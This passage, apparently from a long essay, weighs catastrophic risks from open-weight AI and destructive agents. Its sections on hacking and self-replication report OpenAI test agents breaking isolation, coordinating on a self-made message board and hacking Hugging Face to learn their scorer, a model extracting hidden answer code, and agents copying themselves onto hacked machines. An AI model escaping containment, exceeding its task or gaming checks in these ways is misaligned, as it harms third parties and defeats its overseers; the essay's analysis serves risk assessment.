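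*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes similar measures: controlled access to dangerous models, legal liability for developers, and proof of low risk before any open release. It is unusual in this debate for citing ChaosGPT. Others reason similarly but mainly cite hackers and bioterrorists, who are better examples because both have done real damage.

The main reply concerns marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that anyone who shows that an open model can explain how to make a weapon must also ask whether a search engine or a hosted model would have given the same help, and whether existing defences would stop the attack anyway. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. In July 2024 the National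 Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, took a similar approach. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

The test can favour open release when applied to destructive agents. If a persistent user can talk any hosted model into obeying, as Song and Qi found, an open-weight model adds less than it seems to. It mainly adds privacy, which the espionage case suggests could matter a great deal in a project that lasts for weeks.

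The test also depends on which models are used for comparison. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts as new models are released. If each release is only 10% more dangerous than the last, every one may pass, yet after ten releases the danger has grown 2.6-fold. A fixed limit on total risk would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much risk to allow.

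A company's restraint also achieves little if a competitor goes ahead, so the unilateralist's curse applies to developers too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous. The report proposes common, tiered standards under which developers would release a model openly only when they had credible evidence that its risks were manageable.

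Not everyone who takes the danger seriously favours restricting open models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. The post puts the added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year and the deaths from COVID-19 at 30 million. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.3% or a deadlier disease. The post still advises people worried about losing control of AI not to campaign against such releases, because open models help outside researchers study how to make AI safe. It makes an exception for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly speed up AI research.

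In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander also declines to campaign, but his reason is that he expects criminals to misuse open models and governments to ban them after the first serious harm. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that an attack at the earlier stage would be enough to cause a panic. He also describes an open letter in favour of open weights from Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

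Alexander's approach depends on small disasters coming before large ones. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempted attack before AI makes large ones possible. A ban also wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded, so the world would still be exposed to whatever the best open model at the time could do. His approach is reasonable if that model can cause only limited harm, but otherwise it is too risky.

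Governments have so far paid as much attention to where open models come from as to what they can do. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommended keeping those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to compete with them. This policy might protect companies from hidden faults in foreign software, but it would do little about a user with a destructive goal, who could download an American model and remove its refusals in the same way.

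## Whether a destructive agent could succeed

According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, ChaosGPT was only a warning because it couldn't form successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. By late 2026, agents had broken into a company's servers and could finish some programming tasks that take a person a week. Evidence on whether they could survive and spread was still mixed.

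### Long-term plans

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. Its researchers time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then run agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time of a task that they predict it will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended.

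GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second figure was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had too few long tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a harder set of tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

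A plan to destroy humanity would take much longer than a week. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of a task, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, METR's type of curve gives the chance of success as:

1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Suppose h is 40 hours and the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 8-hour tasks. Then b is about 0.86, and the agent has roughly a 6% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task, which is about six months of one person's work. These numbers are illustrative, and the curve may not hold for tasks that long. A user could run the agent fifty times on a benchmark and expect about three successes, but in the real world the first failure might alert the police.

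Destructive plans also require judgement, which agents are worse at. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times the real one at Google. Faisal reports that the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. A plot against humanity would probably resemble this messy office work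 more than a benchmark task, although a malicious user might accept a success rate far below 80%.

Cheating makes the benchmark results harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR can't count this as solving the task, but a destructive agent could use the same skill.

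### Hacking computers

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to destroy anything or to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, where an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat.

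OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July one of them set up a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face on the internet, and by the following afternoon another agent could run commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

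The attack shows that agents can hack a real company and coordinate a project for days, but these agents also showed poor judgement. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They decided not to submit the flags because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

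A lone user could not easily have repeated the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters against hacking. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse what a fraction of them had done. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a warning shot. That is fair because an open-weight model with the same skills would let a user attack without filters, and computing is getting cheaper.

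### Surviving and spreading

ChaosGPT couldn't have copied itself in full, because its model was on OpenAI's servers. An agent built on an open-weight model can copy its model too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working replica on other machines, including the model and the software around it, without human supervision.

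Studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI agents can replicate themselves. In 2025, Pan and colleagues found that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The same year, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided replication into 20 groups of tasks. Their best model did well on 15, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and keep their copies running. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed both studies and noted that neither showed an agent replicating for a sustained period while also acquiring resources and evading detection.

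*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AI agents hacked into machines in different places and copied themselves onto them, forming a chain of copies. It warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy such agents. Malicious software that spreads by itself is already common, and defenders usually contain it by fixing the flaw it exploits. An AI version could look for new flaws and adapt to what defenders do. But the most capable models need expensive hardware, which limits where their copies can run, and models that fit on home computers are less skilled.

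### Persuasion

ChaosGPT planned to win followers on Twitter and get them to act on its behalf. Chatbots can now match or beat humans at persuading people in conversation, so that plan is less far-fetched than it was in 2023.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AI could tailor its messages to each person, talk with millions of users at once, and exploit the trust of people who treat chatbots as friends. Bengio adds that some people are very suggestible and believe conspiracy theories with far more conviction than the evidence supports.

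Few people would listen to an agent that openly argued for destroying humanity, so an agent with that goal would probably have to hide it. It could openly ask for something harmless, such as a donation, and use the money to hire people. Bengio expects that organised criminals would carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that an AI was paying them.

### From computers to mass death

To kill a large part of humanity, an agent would almost certainly have to cause something physical to happen. Somebody would have to obtain materials, make a weapon and release it, and suppliers, neighbours or the police may notice at any stage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design AI to look for toxic molecules. In six hours it produced designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, but the experiment did not require anyone to make, store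 or spread them. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had chemists and made real sarin, but did not come close to killing a large part of humanity.

The barriers are highest for nuclear weapons, because states tightly control both the material and the bombs. Researchers worry more about biological weapons because the means to make them are easier to get. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. It also reports that the cost of gene synthesis halves about every 15 months, which would make it 16 times cheaper after five years. It argues that AI assistants could multiply both the number of people with the necessary skills and the risk. But an assistant provides knowledge more easily than equipment or laboratory experience, so the number of people able to carry out its instructions will grow more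 slowly than the number who have access to them.

A sceptic can accept that agents will hack, persuade and replicate, and still expect a lone user's agent to fail. It would have less computing power than large companies, and none of the police forces, laboratories and armies that states can use against it. It would also have to avoid detection throughout a long project. Even the hackers who used Claude Code, apparently with a state behind them, got into only a few of their targets. These obstacles are a strong reason to doubt that such an agent could overpower humanity, but they offer less protection against an agent that helps its user release a single contagious pathogen, which would then spread without the agent's help.

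### Good AIs against bad ones

Some technologists expect defenders to win because they have more people and better AI. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on social media that if someone with bad intentions could build an evil AI, large and well-funded groups could build AIs to take it down. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), urging governments and companies to use AI against hackers, terrorists and biological threats. Their position implies a high value for P_D, the probability that defences hold, in Bengio's formula for the risk of catastrophe.

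Andreessen also argues that AI, unlike plutonium, is not a rare material that governments can lock away. Bengio makes the same comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that because anyone can download software, society has to restrict the most dangerous systems before they spread.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the outcome depended on which technologies people chose to build. He proposed "defensive acceleration", which means deliberately speeding up the development of technologies that protect people more than they threaten them. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends similar measures, such as monitoring wastewater for pathogens and improving protective equipment. These measures work regardless of who made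 the pathogen or which AI helped.

Having more defenders doesn't always help, because an attacker can look for the weakest target. If each of 1,000 targets has an independent 99.9% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all of them resist is only about 37%. A single breach is usually survivable, as it was for Hugging Face. But a pathogen can spread from one release to the whole world. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of being detected and sequenced. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. An AI that designed a vaccine in a day would save only part of that time, because people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

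Defenders also need AI they can trust. Bengio expects AI to help detect pathogens, cyberattacks and fraud, but argues that this probably requires safe AI first and won't be enough by itself. For example, Wijk and colleagues had so much material to analyze in the Hugging Face investigation that they had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining.

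### How much time defenders have

In December 2026 the strongest public models are hosted ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. When the best hosted model can complete a 40-hour task, the best open-weight model could complete one of about 22 hours if it is three months behind, or about 13 hours if it is six months behind.

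A lead of a few months is a modest advantage in a direct contest, but it gives defenders time to prepare between when a hosted model acquires a dangerous skill and when anyone can download a model with the same skill. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, especially with help from the stronger model. But a hospital that depends on old equipment may not even have installed the fixes by then, and a country can't improve the ventilation of all its buildings in a few months. Work on defences that take years to build therefore has to start before any model has the skill.

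Bengio's greatest concern is that one developer may find a better algorithm and suddenly get so far ahead that nobody else's AI can counter the new system. Some developers are already speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

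A leap like this would not immediately help someone like ChaosGPT's creator, who could use only what companies offered to the public. If the developer were careful and shared its model with defenders first, they would have more time. The danger would come from a reckless developer, a malicious employee or a thief. Bengio wants trained people to handle such a system under strict procedures, with a committee rather than one person deciding what to ask of it.

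### Restricting access

Restricting access to AI could create a different danger. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued that licensing and restricted access would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, leaving everyone else less able to study AI or defend themselves with it. Howard argued that if AI is powerful enough to threaten civilisation, exclusive control of it could be an equally large threat.

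*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* favours restrictions but devotes a section to this concern. Governments afraid of terrorism might reserve AI for a trusted minority and watch everyone else. AI would let a small group monitor and control a population without millions of willing officials. It could also help a dictatorship survive the death of its leader, when such regimes have often fallen. The paper therefore recommends that a democratically accountable body control the most dangerous systems, with no more surveillance than is needed to keep the risk negligible.

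Bengio replies to such concerns that only superhuman systems that are "not demonstrably safe" need limits. Safe ones could be widely available and would help to defend against dangerous ones. This narrows the disagreement, but a model that is safe on its developer's servers may not be safe once users can remove its refusals. A strict version of Bengio's rule would therefore limit very capable open-weight models, which are the ones Howard most wants people to have. Whoever decided what counts as demonstrably safe would also hold much of the power Howard worries about. Giving hospitals, vaccine researchers and maintainers of important software early access to the strongest models would answer part of his objection by strengthening defenders outside the AI companies, but the companies or governments would still choose who got it.
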